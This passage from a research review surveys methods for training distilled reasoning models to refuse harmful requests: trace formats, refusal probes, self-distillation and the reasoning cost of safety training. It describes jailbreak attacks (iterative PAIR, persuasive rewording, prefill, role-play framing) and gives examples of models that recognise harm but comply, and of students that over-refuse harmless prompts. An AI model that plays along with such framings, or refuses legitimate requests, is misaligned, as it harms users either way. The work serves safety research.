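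*Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which a 3-billion-parameter reasoning model recognized that a request was harmful but still complied. The model had been told to check for harm, and the user asked for a sexist email about a colleague. The model wrote that this would be unethical and illegal, noted that the user had asked for it, and produced a sample. The paper attributes this to the structure of the training data, in which a trace first restates the problem and then solves it, with no step where the model can decline.

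Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *SAFEPATH*, report a more drastic test that also needs no training. They closed the reasoning block as soon as it opened, so the model had to answer immediately. Harmful responses on StrongREJECT fell from 49.2% to 0.0% for the 7B model and from 37.3% to 0.4% for the 8B. The 7B model's score on a hard mathematics test halved, so this isn't a practical fix. But the drop in harmful responses is hard to reconcile with the idea that these models haven't learned to refuse.

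The result is a little surprising, since most R1-distilled models never had the safety training that teaches Instruct models to refuse. The behaviour may come from chatbot conversations in the pre-training text or from refusals among R1's outputs, but these experiments can't distinguish between the two sources.

### What students pick up from R1's own traces

Zhang and colleagues at Tsinghua University and Huawei ran the most thorough test of how much a trace needs to contain. In their study, released in May 2025 and published at the ACL conference in July 2026, they kept the prompts and the number of examples fixed and changed how the traces were written.

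Zhang and colleagues combined 200 harmful questions with 20 hand-written jailbreak templates to make 4,000 prompts, and a teacher responded to each one. ReasoningShield, a guard model that reads the trace as well as the answer, removed unsafe responses. They then drew 1,000 examples from the rest and added 100 harmless questions with R1's answers. The students were the 7B, 8B and 32B R1-distilled models and Qwen3-14B, a newer reasoning model.

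The test consists of 50 harmful questions asked in three ways: in plain words, in a persuasive rewording by another model, and in versions that another model keeps revising after seeing the student's responses. The last, an iterative attack called PAIR, is the hardest to resist. Each question is worth two percentage points, so small differences between types of trace mean little.

Zhang and colleagues first trained the students on R1's unmodified traces. This made most of the students much safer on plain questions. The 7B student's attack success rate, for example, fell from 60% to 20%. The training helped much less against the iterative attack, where the average success rate across the four students fell from 76% to 63%, and Qwen3-14B's fell only from 92% to 90%.

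To find out why, they read the traces and identified five risky patterns.

| Pattern | What happens in the response |
|---|---|
| Lack of safety awareness | The teacher treats a harmful request as an ordinary technical or creative task and never mentions the harm. |
| Strong vacillation | The teacher notices the harm but weighs up whether to provide the harmful content anyway, for example because it might be for a story. |
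| Weak vacillation | The teacher decides against the harmful content but considers how far to go along with the harmless framing, such as a character the user wants it to play. |
| Harmful additions | While discussing the request, the teacher mentions details that would help someone carry it out. |
| Reasoning-answer inconsistency | The reasoning and the answer disagree, as when the teacher concludes that it should refuse and then helps. |

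Zhang and colleagues group strong vacillation, weak vacillation and harmful additions as "overthinking", because in all three the teacher keeps generating text after identifying the problem.

### Why weak vacillation gets past the filter

One of R1's traces shows how weak vacillation works. The user asks for help hiring a killer and wants two replies, one from a cautious assistant and one from a reckless character. R1 rules out giving real instructions, then considers how to keep the reckless character convincing without saying anything harmful. The trace contains nothing dangerous for a guard model to reject.

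OpenAI's o3 labelled the patterns before and after filtering. Most of them became much rarer, but the share of weak vacillation rose from 0.33 to 0.66 because the filter removed other kinds of bad trace and left this kind in.

Zhang and colleagues then trained the 7B student on three sets of 250 examples. The first was a sample of the filtered data. The second excluded every risky pattern except weak vacillation and made the student no safer than the first did. The third also excluded weak vacillation, and attack success fell from 45% to 21%.

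That is a large effect, though the clean set may differ in other ways. Only about 264 of the 4,000 original responses (6.6%) are free of all five patterns, so the clean set of 250 must contain nearly all of them. Their prompts were presumably the easiest for R1 to refuse outright, and they may over-represent certain jailbreak templates.

Zhang and colleagues take the result as a sign that long reasoning can do damage. The teacher keeps reasoning about the framing after it has decided to refuse, and the student learns to play along with that framing. This fits the switch view, since the useful part of the trace ends early. But it also counts against a strict version of that view, because the teacher rejects the harmful request in every weak-vacillation trace. If traces only switched refusals on, the rest of the text shouldn't matter. Students evidently copy more than the decision to refuse.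 They may learn to play along from the answers as well as from the reasoning, because a teacher that decides to stay in character will usually do so in its answer too.

### A stricter prompt for the teacher

Discarding over 93% of the data is wasteful, so Zhang and colleagues changed how they prompted R1. They first borrowed a prompt from RealSafe-R1, an earlier safety dataset. The prompt instructs the teacher to watch for illegal or unethical requests and refuse the clear ones. The iterative attack's average success rate was 26% with these traces, compared with 63% with the copied ones.

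Their own prompt is stricter. R1 must assess the risk first and, if the request breaks the rules, refuse immediately in both the reasoning and the answer, "without considering any alternative ways to fulfill the request", even for fiction. The answer must open with "Sorry". With these "improved" traces, the average fell to 13%.

The prompt mentions illegal and unethical requests but includes no policies defining them, so R1 has to decide what they are. STAR-1's teacher had eight written policies to cite. When Zhang and colleagues ran the same tests on STAR-1's 7B and 32B students, both refused nearly all the plain questions, but the iterative attack succeeded 42% of the time against the 7B student and 46% against the 32B. The rates for students trained on the improved traces were 12% and 8%.

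This shows that a student can become quite resistant to jailbreaks without training on traces that cite a policy. It doesn't show that policies are useless, because all of Zhang and colleagues' harmful training prompts are jailbreaks, so their students were trained far more on refusing disguised requests.

### Short traces and fill-in templates

If the useful part of a trace is the decision to refuse, a much shorter trace should work about as well. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o write two kinds of shorter trace. For the short traces, they told it to consider safety and keep its reasoning brief. For the template traces, it marked yes or no for each of eight fixed types of unsafe content, such as hate, self-harm and privacy, and then drew a conclusion. Including the answer, both kinds average 155 to 176 tokens, compared with 397 for the improved traces and 566 for the copied ones. Every example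 in a final set had an empty reasoning block followed by the same one-sentence refusal.

The table gives attack success rates for two of the students, in percent.

| Training traces | 7B, plain | 7B, persuasive | 7B, iterative | Qwen3-14B, plain | Qwen3-14B, persuasive | Qwen3-14B, iterative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60 | 64 | 66 | 4 | 84 | 92 |
| Copied from R1 | 20 | 40 | 54 | 8 | 76 | 90 |
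| RealSafe prompt | 4 | 8 | 32 | 0 | 8 | 32 |
| Improved prompt | 4 | 4 | 12 | 0 | 2 | 18 |
| Short | 4 | 2 | 16 | 0 | 10 | 28 |
| Template | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| No reasoning | 62 | 64 | 64 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Across all four students, the iterative attack succeeded 13.5% of the time against short traces and 7% against templates, so neither did noticeably worse than the improved traces at 13%. Templates gave the best result of the three, even though filling in a checklist takes little careful deliberation. Oddly, the 7B template student complied with six of the 50 plain questions but none of the disguised ones, possibly because its harmful training prompts were all disguised.

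The teacher changes along with the format here, since R1 wrote the improved traces and GPT-4o the short ones. To test the teacher's effect, Zhang and colleagues swapped teachers for the 7B student. Average attack success rose from 6.7% to 14.7% for improved traces when Gemini 2.5 Pro replaced R1, and from 7.3% to 14.7% for short traces when Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced GPT-4o. Each swap roughly doubled the number of successful attacks, a larger difference than the one between short and long traces, though Zhang and colleagues describe the teacher's influence as slight. Both kinds of trace still led to far fewer successful attacks than copied traces did.

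*R1-ACT* reports a similar result with an even simpler trace. The trace opens with a sentence restating the request, followed by a sentence from GPT-4o that begins "I think this instruction is harmful because" and a stock line saying that no more thought is needed. The harmful examples have no final answer. After training on 900 harmful examples and 100 harmless ones, the 7B student complied with 17.1% of harmful requests, down from 79.1%, and the 8B student with 9.8%, down from 79.4%. In the same tests, STAR-1's students complied with 22.3% and 17.5%, after training on examples about twice as long.

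### Leaving the reasoning out altogether

If traces only switch on refusals the student already knows, training without reasoning should work too, so the no-reasoning set is the hardest test for this view. Training on that set left the 7B student's average attack success rate unchanged at 63.3%. It roughly halved the rate for the 8B and 32B students, to 34.7% and 26.7%, but the short traces lowered it much further. The 32B student's score on a mathematics test also dropped from 92.2% to 52.2%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that safe decisions require at least a little reasoning.

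They report that when the student detects the harm, it leaves the reasoning block empty and refuses. When it doesn't, it reasons at length in its old style and may help with the request. The student therefore has to decide whether to refuse before its first word of reasoning, and if it misses the harm then, it has no later step at which to catch it.

Qwen3-14B is the exception. Training it on safety data without any reasoning cut the average attack success rate from 60% to 1.3%, the best result for any type of trace. Before training, it complied with only 4% of the plain questions, so the training could build on refusals it already made. Qwen3 models also have a mode that skips reasoning by starting from an empty reasoning block, so the format was probably familiar. But its score on a programming test fell from 63.9% to 25.9%, while its mathematics scores held up.

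Other groups' results suggest that the 7B failure may not be a general rule. STAR-1 improved the same model substantially by training it on answers alone. In and colleagues also trained it on refusals without reasoning, and its compliance fell from 79.2% to 3.3%, but its average reasoning score dropped by 17 points.

Part of the discrepancy may come from the mixture of training data. Zhang and colleagues' refusals are 17 tokens long, and their harmless examples average about 1,430. So 1,000 refusals total 17,000 tokens and 100 harmless answers total over 140,000. If every token counts equally in the loss, only about a tenth of the training was on refusals. With short traces, the share is about half. The refusal set from In and colleagues had no harmless examples. The mixture can't be the full explanation, because the same one worked very well on Qwen3-14B, but the no-reasoning students still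 differed from the others in more than the absence of reasoning.

### Where the refusal disappears

Some researchers have looked for the switch inside the model. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal state $h_j$ at token $j$ and estimates the probability of a refusal:

$$P(\text{refusal}\mid h_j) = \sigma(w^{\top}h_j + b)$$

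Here $w$ and $b$ are learned from 256 examples, and $\sigma$ is again the sigmoid function. Yin and colleagues call the output the refusal score and track it from the start of the prompt to the end of the reasoning.

In the poorly protected models, including the R1-distilled ones, the score rises as the model processes a harmful request and reasons about it, then levels off at about the height seen in well-protected models. The score then collapses at the last few tokens, where the model closes its reasoning block. Yin and colleagues call this drop the refusal cliff. Well-protected reasoning models have little or no cliff. Cutting the reasoning short shrinks the cliff and makes refusals more common.

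They traced the drop to a small number of attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Disabling 3% of the heads changed the models' behavior, bringing attack success below 10%. This matters because a probe alone can mislead. Its refusal examples came from harmful prompts and its other examples from ordinary conversations, so a high score may reflect only a dangerous subject, not an intention to refuse.

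Yin and colleagues used the cliff to choose training data. For each example they subtracted the score at the end of the reasoning from the score on the plateau:

$$\text{MS} = I_{\text{plateau}} - I_{\text{end}}$$

A request that scores 0.9 on the plateau and 0.2 at the end has a misalignment score of 0.7, which marks it as one where the model detects the harm and then disregards it. Fine-tuning the 7B model on the 700 highest-scoring of 40,000 WildJailbreak examples, or about 1.7%, cut attack success from 31.2% to 3.0% on plain harmful requests and from 38.0% to 6.0% on WildJailbreak's jailbreaks. Fine-tuning on all 40,000 reduced both rates to 1.0%.

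If 700 examples repair most of the damage, the model probably isn't learning about harm from scratch. It is less clear that using the cliff to choose those examples made them effective. Yin and colleagues compare them with larger sets chosen by other methods, but not with 700 examples picked at random. Large gains also came from 900 harmful prompts that In and colleagues picked at random.

Studies also disagree about where the refusal signal is lost. *First Token Matters* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared R1-distilled models with Instruct models from the same families and found that the signal collapses at the first token of the reasoning, not the last. The distilled models nearly always open with a word like "Okay". Forcing them to open with a safety-related word such as "Safety" instead reduced unsafe responses on StrongREJECT from 37.4% to 4.5% for the 8B model and from 49.2% to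 20.1% for the 7B model. The two groups measure refusal differently, so both may be right about their own signal. They agree that the model detects the harm while processing the request and that something later interferes with refusal.

### How little it takes to turn refusals back on

Jeung and colleagues' method, SafePath, trains the student only to begin its reasoning about harmful prompts with "Let's think about safety first". It uses no teacher-written traces, and the student generates the rest of the reasoning on its own. Training the 8B model takes a minute and a half. Under the iterative attack, SafePath cut the 8B model's attack success rate from 95.0% to 26.3% and the 7B model's from 66.3% to 27.5%. Training on direct refusals cut them only to 88.5% and 63.8%. In a separate test, as few as eight safety examples produced much of the gain.

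Yang and colleagues went further and left the model's weights unchanged. They trained only a single artificial token, placed at the start of the reasoning, on 1,000 examples prepared the same way as STAR-1's. For the 8B model, that token consists of 4,096 numbers. The table compares the percentage of unsafe responses with this token and after full STAR-1 training.

| Test, 8B model | Before | One learned token | Full STAR-1 training |
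|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT, plain requests | 37.3 | 2.2 | 0.3 |
| WildJailbreak, disguised requests | 50.8 | 23.2 | 7.8 |
| Automatically optimised jailbreaks | 62.0 | 25.3 | 3.8 |

This is probably the best evidence for the switch view, and it also indicates where that view fails. One token can hardly contain eight policies, yet it produced nearly all of STAR-1's improvement on plain requests and between half and two-thirds of it on disguised ones. Yang and colleagues suggest that a strong jailbreak interferes earlier, when the model is judging whether the request is harmful. In that case the student hasn't recognised the harm, so a switch has nothing to act on. The student has to get better at recognising harm, which full training seems to help with.

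### Why easy verdicts can't settle the question

Supporters of richer traces can accept nearly all of these results and still reject the conclusion. Each of Zhang and colleagues' 50 test questions asks for something plainly harmful, and the attacks change only the wording around it. As with STAR-1's tests, a crude checklist that ends in a refusal does no worse than a richer trace. Zhang and colleagues compared traces of different lengths for a request to make a deadly toxin and noted that the longer one considers whether the user is merely curious, which rarely changes the verdict. Curiosity shouldn't change the verdict on a toxin, but when a user asks how a common medicine becomes dangerous, the decision may depend mostly on their likely purpose. Short traces have not been shown to handle such cases as well as long ones.

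The failures of the one-sentence check also suggest that traces only switch on refusals the student already knows. In one of In and colleagues' examples, a user asks how to make and store a toxic gas at home, "purely for educational purposes". The student labels the request harmless and starts to answer it. The 7B student complied with 6.7% of StrongREJECT's plain requests but 31.6% of WildJailbreak's disguised ones. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, tried the same training on four newer reasoning models with harder prompts, and it made three of them less safe. Richer traces didn't clearly fix this, since most of the methods they tested improved safety but led to more refusals of harmless requests, and didn't make the reasoning more deliberative.

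Students find it harder still to refuse when they have to infer the harm. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) describes a test in which fragments of a harmful goal are scattered through a long text and no single passage reveals it. The 7B students trained with SafePath and STAR-1 both responded safely every time the goal was stated directly. When they had to piece it together, 18% of the SafePath student's responses were unsafe, as were 45% of the STAR-1 student's. This is what we would expect if the traces act as a switch that depends on spotting harm at the outset. But the STAR-1 student, which had copied a thousand policy-based traces, did considerably worse than the SafePath student, which had learned a single opening sentence and was left to reason in its own words.

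## The case for training students on their own outputs

A student trained on R1's traces has to learn R1's phrasing and its habits of checking and backtracking along with its verdicts. Some researchers think this does more harm than good. They argue that a model that can already solve hard problems has its own way of reasoning, and that copying another model's text pulls it away from that. The student may lose some ability in mathematics or coding and may not become much safer, because much of what it copies has nothing to do with safety. These researchers would rather have the student write its own safety traces, or have a teacher score the student's own text.

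Like the switch view, this one assumes that students already know a good deal about harm. But it also predicts that two sets of traces with the same prompts and verdicts will have different effects if different models wrote them.

### Off-policy and on-policy objectives

Distillation is off-policy when the student trains on text the teacher wrote. It is on-policy when the student writes the text and the teacher scores it. ("Policy" here means a model's way of choosing its next word, and has nothing to do with content rules.)

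Let $T(v)$ and $S(v)$ be the probabilities that the teacher and the student assign to token $v$ at some point in a text. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart the two are:

$$D(T\,\|\,S)=\sum_v T(v)\log\frac{T(v)}{S(v)}$$

Swapping $T$ and $S$ gives a different number. Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Native Safety Travel?*, define the two kinds of distillation with opposite orders, where $y$ is a response and $t$ a position in it:

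$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{off}}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim T}\sum_t D(T_t\,\|\,S_t),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{on}}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim S}\sum_t D(S_t\,\|\,T_t)$$

The off-policy loss uses forward KL, KL(teacher || student). Supervised fine-tuning on a teacher's traces approximates minimizing this divergence, because its expected loss differs from forward KL only by a constant that doesn't depend on the student. The on-policy loss uses reverse KL, KL(student || teacher).

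Suppose an answer to a harmful request can start with one of only two tokens. In the first row below, the teacher and student both refuse but word it differently. In the second, the teacher refuses, but the student complies half the time.

| Possible tokens | Teacher | Student | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sorry" / "Unfortunately" | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.99 / 0.01 | 1.61 | 0.64 |
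| "Sorry" / "Sure" | 0.99 / 0.01 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.64 | 1.61 |

In this example, forward KL penalises the student more for lacking one of the teacher's mannerisms than for complying with half of the harmful requests, while reverse KL penalises compliance more. The numbers are chosen to make the contrast sharp, but they show why someone worried about style might prefer reverse KL.

The source of the training text also matters. If the student tends to begin "Sure, first you", a careful teacher's traces will contain no such opening, so the student never learns how to recover from it. In on-policy training, the student writes the text, and the teacher scores the next word after that opening. This is slow because the student has to keep writing new text throughout training. The source of the text can be chosen separately from the divergence, and some of the methods described below score the student's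 text with forward KL or a mixture.

### What safety training costs

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) named the problem in *Safety Tax*. They fine-tuned s1.1-32B, a reasoning model built on a Qwen Instruct model, on 1,000 harmful questions with safe responses. One version used SafeChain's traces, and the other used DirectRefusal, a dataset they made in which every example has the same short piece of reasoning followed by a refusal. The reasoning column shows the average score on three tests of mathematics and science, and the last column shows the percentage of 1,000 harmful questions that drew a harmful answer.

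| Model | Reasoning | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen Instruct, before reasoning training | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| s1.1-32B | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | 56.3 | 30.8 |
| s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal | 32.5 | 0.8 |

DirectRefusal made the model very safe but left it worse at reasoning than it was before it became a reasoning model. *SAVeR²* (2026) formally defines the safety tax as the amount by which safety training lowers the reasoning score, or zero if the score doesn't drop.

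The size of the tax varies a lot between models. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, training on SafeChain lowered s1.1-32B's score by 7 points but the R1-distilled 32B model's by only one point, or two questions. Huang and colleagues suggest that this is because a model closely related to the R1-distilled one wrote SafeChain. But the R1-distilled model's rate of harmful answers also fell by only 9 points, compared with 30 for s1.1-32B, so it may have changed less overall. A third model, LIMO, lost 8 points on GPQA and became no safer.

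### Rewriting the traces in the student's words

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, tested this explanation by changing the wording of the traces while keeping their content. They gave the student, s1.1-7B, each trace from an existing dataset and asked it to "express this reasoning in your own words", then did the same with the answer. They kept the original if a rewrite ran past 5,000 tokens or commented on the task instead of doing it. The student started with a reasoning score of 57.8 and a safety rate of 38.3%.

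| Training data | Reasoning, original text | Reasoning, rewritten | Safety, original text | Safety, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 | 99.5 | 96.3 |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 98.4 | 98.4 |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 98.4 | 98.1 |

Rewriting helped a great deal with DirectRefusal and R1-ACT, but only slightly with STAR-1. The first two use fixed templates, while STAR-1's traces are long and varied. Rewriting a template reduces repetition as well as changing the style, so much of the damage may come from training on a thousand near-identical traces, and less from another model having written them.

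Xie and colleagues also report that reasoning gets worse as the student drifts from its original distribution. They measured drift by comparing the trained model's answers to mathematics problems with the original model's. This measure creates some of the correlation by itself, because a model that can no longer solve a problem will write a different answer. Their better evidence is an experiment that kept the training set at 600 DirectRefusal examples and varied how many were rewritten. Accuracy rose from 29.0% with none rewritten to 66.4% with all of them rewritten. These results still seem very noisy, since another run with 600 unrewritten examples apparently scored 16.4%.

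They then cut the training data to ten examples. Ten from STAR-1 raised the safety rate from 38.3% to 98.2%, almost the same as with the full thousand, and ten from DirectRefusal or R1-ACT raised it to 88% or 89%. Like SafePath's gains from eight examples, this supports the switch view at least as much as it supports self-generated data. However, the student trained on ten STAR-1 examples became overcautious, answering under a third of XSTest's harmless prompts.

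### ThinkSafe

Instead of rewriting existing traces, the student can write its own from scratch. In *ThinkSafe*, a frozen copy of the student receives each harmful prompt preceded by an instruction such as "The following prompt is harmful. You should refuse to answer the prompt." The copy then writes its own reasoning and refusal. It answers harmless prompts without any added instruction. Llama Guard discards the unsafe responses, and the student trains on the rest with the instruction removed. The prompts come from SafeChain, so only the responses are new.

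The students were good at writing refusals. Llama Guard rejected under 5% of those from Qwen3 0.6B, the smallest student, and 0.2% of those from Qwen3 8B. The R1-distilled 1.5B model had the highest rejection rate, at 13%.

The instruction is essential. Training Qwen3 8B on responses it wrote without the instruction, filtered by SafeChain's five-out-of-five rule, made it no safer, probably because nearly all the prompts that survived the filter were ones it already handled well.

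*ThinkSafe* also offers a short proof of why self-written text should disturb the student least. Let $S$ now be the student's distribution over whole responses, $\alpha$ the share of them that the filter accepts, and $S^{+}$ the same distribution with the rejected responses removed. For any distribution $R$ of accepted responses,

$$D(R\,\|\,S) = -\log\alpha + D(R\,\|\,S^{+}).$$

The first term is the same whoever writes the responses, and is 0.69 if the filter accepts half of the student's output. The second term is zero only when $R$ is $S^{+}$, so using a different author increases the total. The refusal instruction weakens this argument slightly, because a model told to refuse doesn't word its refusals quite as it would unprompted. Being close to the training text also doesn't guarantee a better model. In practice, the difference in closeness is large. Qwen3 1.7B had a perplexity (roughly,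 how poorly it predicts a text) of 1.55 on its own traces and 7.35 on STAR-1's.

The table gives each student's failure rate and average reasoning score. The failure rate averages unsafe responses on three benchmarks with refusals of harmless XSTest prompts, so lower is better.

| Student | Before | SafeChain | STAR-1 | ThinkSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 48.2 / 45.0 | 45.3 / 39.9 | 41.9 / 41.7 | 29.7 / 44.0 |
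| Qwen3 4B | 22.6 / 74.5 | 31.6 / 73.9 | 20.4 / 74.6 | 5.1 / 77.2 |
| R1-distilled 1.5B | 50.2 / 53.8 | 45.8 / 53.5 | 47.7 / 52.2 | 42.2 / 57.3 |
| R1-distilled 7B | 43.7 / 69.2 | 38.0 / 69.3 | 38.0 / 68.2 | 29.5 / 69.6 |
| R1-distilled 8B | 39.1 / 67.7 | 33.7 / 64.1 | 13.6 / 64.5 | 19.1 / 67.6 |

ThinkSafe looks clearly better than teacher-written data here, except that STAR-1 made the 8B model safer. But I would not rely on the STAR-1 column. In this test, the 7B model trained on STAR-1 gave unsafe responses to 48% of StrongREJECT's prompts, whereas Wang and colleagues' 7B student was safe on 93% of prompts across four benchmarks. A likely reason is that ThinkSafe's experiments used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights, and STAR-1's thousand examples may have been too few for this method.

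*EOPSA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) later reran both methods in a different set-up and got a different safety result. On the R1-distilled 7B model, STAR-1 reached a safety rate of 92.0% and ThinkSafe 70.4%. STAR-1 was also safer on Qwen3 1.7B, at 88.3% to 79.5%, and the two were about level on Qwen3 4B. ThinkSafe preserved 1.5 to 3 points more reasoning ability than STAR-1 on the Qwen students but slightly less on the R1-distilled one. ThinkSafe's advantage on harmless requests held up best, with its students refusing them far less often than STAR-1's.

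### Larger teachers, unrelated teachers and missing reasoning

*ThinkSafe* tests whether it matters which model writes the training responses by changing only that model and keeping the prompts, instruction and filter fixed. Larger models from the same family were not reliably better teachers. For the R1-distilled 1.5B student, an 8B teacher improved both safety and reasoning, but training on the student's own responses gave more reasoning ability for each point of safety gained.

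Swapping data between Qwen3 1.7B and the R1-distilled 1.5B model, which are similar in size but come from different families, produced a more striking result. Training on the R1 model's text lowered the Qwen model's reasoning score by 22.6 points, to about 42%. Some decline is unsurprising because the R1 model is the weaker reasoner, but it scores 54% itself. Copying a weaker model can't explain why the Qwen model fell well below that score, though a clash of styles might.

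The reverse swap fits this view less well. Training the R1 model on Qwen's text hurt its reasoning but lowered its safety failure rate by 14.3 points, compared with 8 points after training on its own text.

In another of the paper's experiments, removing the reasoning from the refusals raised the failure rate from 29.5% to 44.4% for the R1-distilled 7B model, which is no better than before training, and from 19.1% to 33.7% for the 8B. This matches Zhang and colleagues' result for the 7B model. A student trained on its own answers still needs some safety reasoning.

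### A teacher that scores the student's text

ThinkSafe's data is self-written but still off-policy, because the student trains on a fixed set of responses while its own outputs change as it learns. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) argues that this accounts for some of the remaining tax. In its method, OPSA, the student responds to the bare prompt, and a frozen copy of the same model scores every token to provide the training signal. The copy also sees a safety instruction, or an instruction to be helpful if the prompt is harmless.

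The student can learn safer behavior from the teacher, a copy of itself that is given a safety instruction, only if the instruction makes the teacher's responses safer. Fu and colleagues wrote 30 candidate instructions and measured each one's teacher flip rate, the share of harmful prompts on which adding the instruction turns an unsafe response into a safe one. They trained three models with three instructions whose flip rates ranged from 9% to 78%, and instructions with higher flip rates always produced safer students.

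Compared with ThinkSafe on the same prompts, OPSA reduced harmful responses by 4.7 points and improved reasoning by 3.0 points on average across five students. The gains varied across attacks. For the R1-distilled 8B model, an attack in which the attacker writes the first words of the response succeeded 0.4% of the time, down from 8.2% with ThinkSafe. But hand-written jailbreaks succeeded 20.9% of the time, up from 10.8% with ThinkSafe, and OPSA outperformed ThinkSafe against the iterative attack on only two of the five students. This pattern makes sense because the training signal is strongest in the first ten tokens, where the copy and the student disagree most, so the student mainly learns how to begin a response.

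This comparison may not isolate on-policy training, because OPSA used an instruction chosen for its flip rate and ThinkSafe apparently kept its stock one. *ThinkSafe* also compares the two methods using the same teacher instruction, but only on one small model, Qwen3 0.6B. On-policy training gave a slightly higher reasoning score there (45.7% against 44.0%) and almost the same failure rate (28.9% against 29.7%), but took 37 hours instead of three.

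### Even a copy of the student has a different style

Even a copy of the student can impose a different style on it, because adding an instruction changes how a model writes. When Liu and colleagues compared a student with its instructed copy, about 8% of the tokens accounted for 80% of the divergence, and 71% of those tokens had nothing to do with safety. They were function words, changes of phrasing, or places where both models ranked the same word first but gave it different probabilities.

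Their method, EOPSA, trains only on the tokens where the copy turns towards refusing or checking, such as where the student would write "make" and the copy would write "check". On the R1-distilled 7B model, it reached a safety rate of 96.1% with no loss of reasoning ability. A simpler version, tested on Qwen3 1.7B, trained only on the tokens that signal a turn to checking, fewer than one per response. It raised the safety rate from 54.4% to 89.3%, compared with 83.5% for training on every token. The useful training signal seems to come from a very small part of the teacher's text.

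*SafeSteer* (Li, An and colleagues, 2026) goes further in the same direction, with ordinary chat models. The teacher is a copy of the student with a "refusal direction" added to its internal state, a vector computed from the difference between how the model represents harmful and harmless requests. This teacher refuses everything, including harmless requests. The student writes responses to just 100 harmful prompts, and the loss compares the two models on only 50 tokens associated with refusal. For Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, average attack success fell from 4.6% to 1.5%, with general ability unchanged. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, it fell only from 3.8% to 3.5%. These students were already quite safe, and a teacher that refuses everything can't teach them to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, so the method can only strengthen a distinction the student already makes.

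Self-distillation can also make a model less helpful. In *Constitutional On-Policy Safety Distillation*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) worked with models that read both images and text. They gave the teacher, a copy of the model, a written set of safety principles and trained the student against it with reverse KL. The student became safer, but its answers shrank into short, cautious formulas, and judges preferred them to the original model's for helpfulness only 25% of the time. The principles had made the teacher terse, and reverse KL made the student even terser because it penalises anything the teacher rarely writes.

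Wen and colleagues fixed this by first fine-tuning the teacher with the principles in its prompt. The training data combined the model's own answers to ordinary questions with safe answers that stronger models wrote and the student's base model rewrote. After the 4B student was trained on-policy with this teacher, judges preferred it to the original 78% of the time for safety and 81% for helpfulness. As in the data swap, self-written text protected ability more clearly than it improved safety. Leaving out the self-written answers hardly affected safety but lowered the score on a visual mathematics test from 72.7% to 64.6%.

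### Judgment the student lacks

One objection is that a student can't show judgment in its traces that it doesn't have. *ThinkSafe* concedes that it assumes the student retains some safety knowledge from earlier training. The method's instruction also tells the student that the prompt is harmful, so the student doesn't have to detect the harm itself and only has to produce a plausible reason for the verdict. If it doesn't understand why a disguised request is dangerous, its trace may contain a poor reason, and Llama Guard will still accept the trace as long as the text is safe.

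The student still gets some outside guidance, because each SafeChain prompt is labelled harmful or harmless, and those labels determine which prompts get the instruction. The student can therefore learn that certain requests are harmful even if its explanations are poor. But the labels can't teach it a rule that is new to it, or a reason that would apply to new kinds of cases.

Defenders of on-policy training reply that a teacher can correct the student without replacing its style. If the student starts to go wrong, a better-informed teacher can raise the probability of the right next word. This doesn't help much when the teacher is a copy of the student, because, as Shang and colleagues point out, such a teacher is only as safe as the student is when prompted. Correction also has to come early. Liu and colleagues let the instructed copy take over partway through the student's unsafe responses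 and found that it rescued fewer of them the more the student had already written. They therefore capped responses at 128 tokens early in training and allowed 1,024 only once the copy could rescue at least 75%.

The reply is stronger with an outside teacher. Shang and colleagues used SafeLM-1.7B, which learned safety during pretraining from web text that its developers had rewritten to be safe or turned into refusals and educational articles. Models like this stay safe after later fine-tuning on something else. They tested whether an ordinary model of the same size, SmolLM2-1.7B, could acquire that durability. All the models below also had standard safety training. The figures are average attack success rates before and after fine-tuning on school mathematics.

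| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The safety-pretrained model itself | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Student, no distillation | 2.6 | 14.2 |
| Student, off-policy from the safety-pretrained teacher | 0.3 | 15.5 |
| Student, on-policy from the safety-pretrained teacher | 0.2 | 5.2 |
| Student, on-policy from an ordinary safety-trained teacher | 1.8 | 15.8 |

Before the extra fine-tuning, the off-policy and on-policy students looked equally safe. Afterwards, only the on-policy student of the safety-pretrained teacher kept most of its safety. It also averaged 48.2% on tests of general ability, compared with the teacher's 27.4%, so it gained some of the teacher's safety without its weaker general ability. Larger Llama students gained less. After the extra fine-tuning, attacks on the 8B model succeeded 11.9% of the time, compared with 16.7% without distillation. The advantage disappeared when at least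 a fifth of the extra fine-tuning data was harmful.

This is the best evidence that an on-policy teacher can give a student something it didn't have. But the evidence is about durability, and these students don't write reasoning traces. The off-policy version also used forward KL while the on-policy version used reverse KL, so the result could be due to either the source of the text or the direction of the loss.

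To tell whether the student's main problem is missing judgment or the unfamiliar style of its training text, researchers would need requests that the student gets wrong even with a safety instruction. They could then train four copies of one reasoning model, varying the teacher (the model itself with a safety instruction, or a stronger model) and which model writes the text (the teacher or the student), while keeping the direction of the loss the same. If the student lacks judgment, the stronger teacher should produce better results on those requests, whichever model writes the text. If style is the main problem, training on the stronger teacher's traces should reduce reasoning ability the most and bring little improvement on the hard requests. None of the studies here tests all four combinations. ThinkSafe's data swap and Shang and colleagues' comparison each cover part of the design, and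 both test mostly on requests that are easy to judge.

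## Small classifiers trained to reason from a written policy

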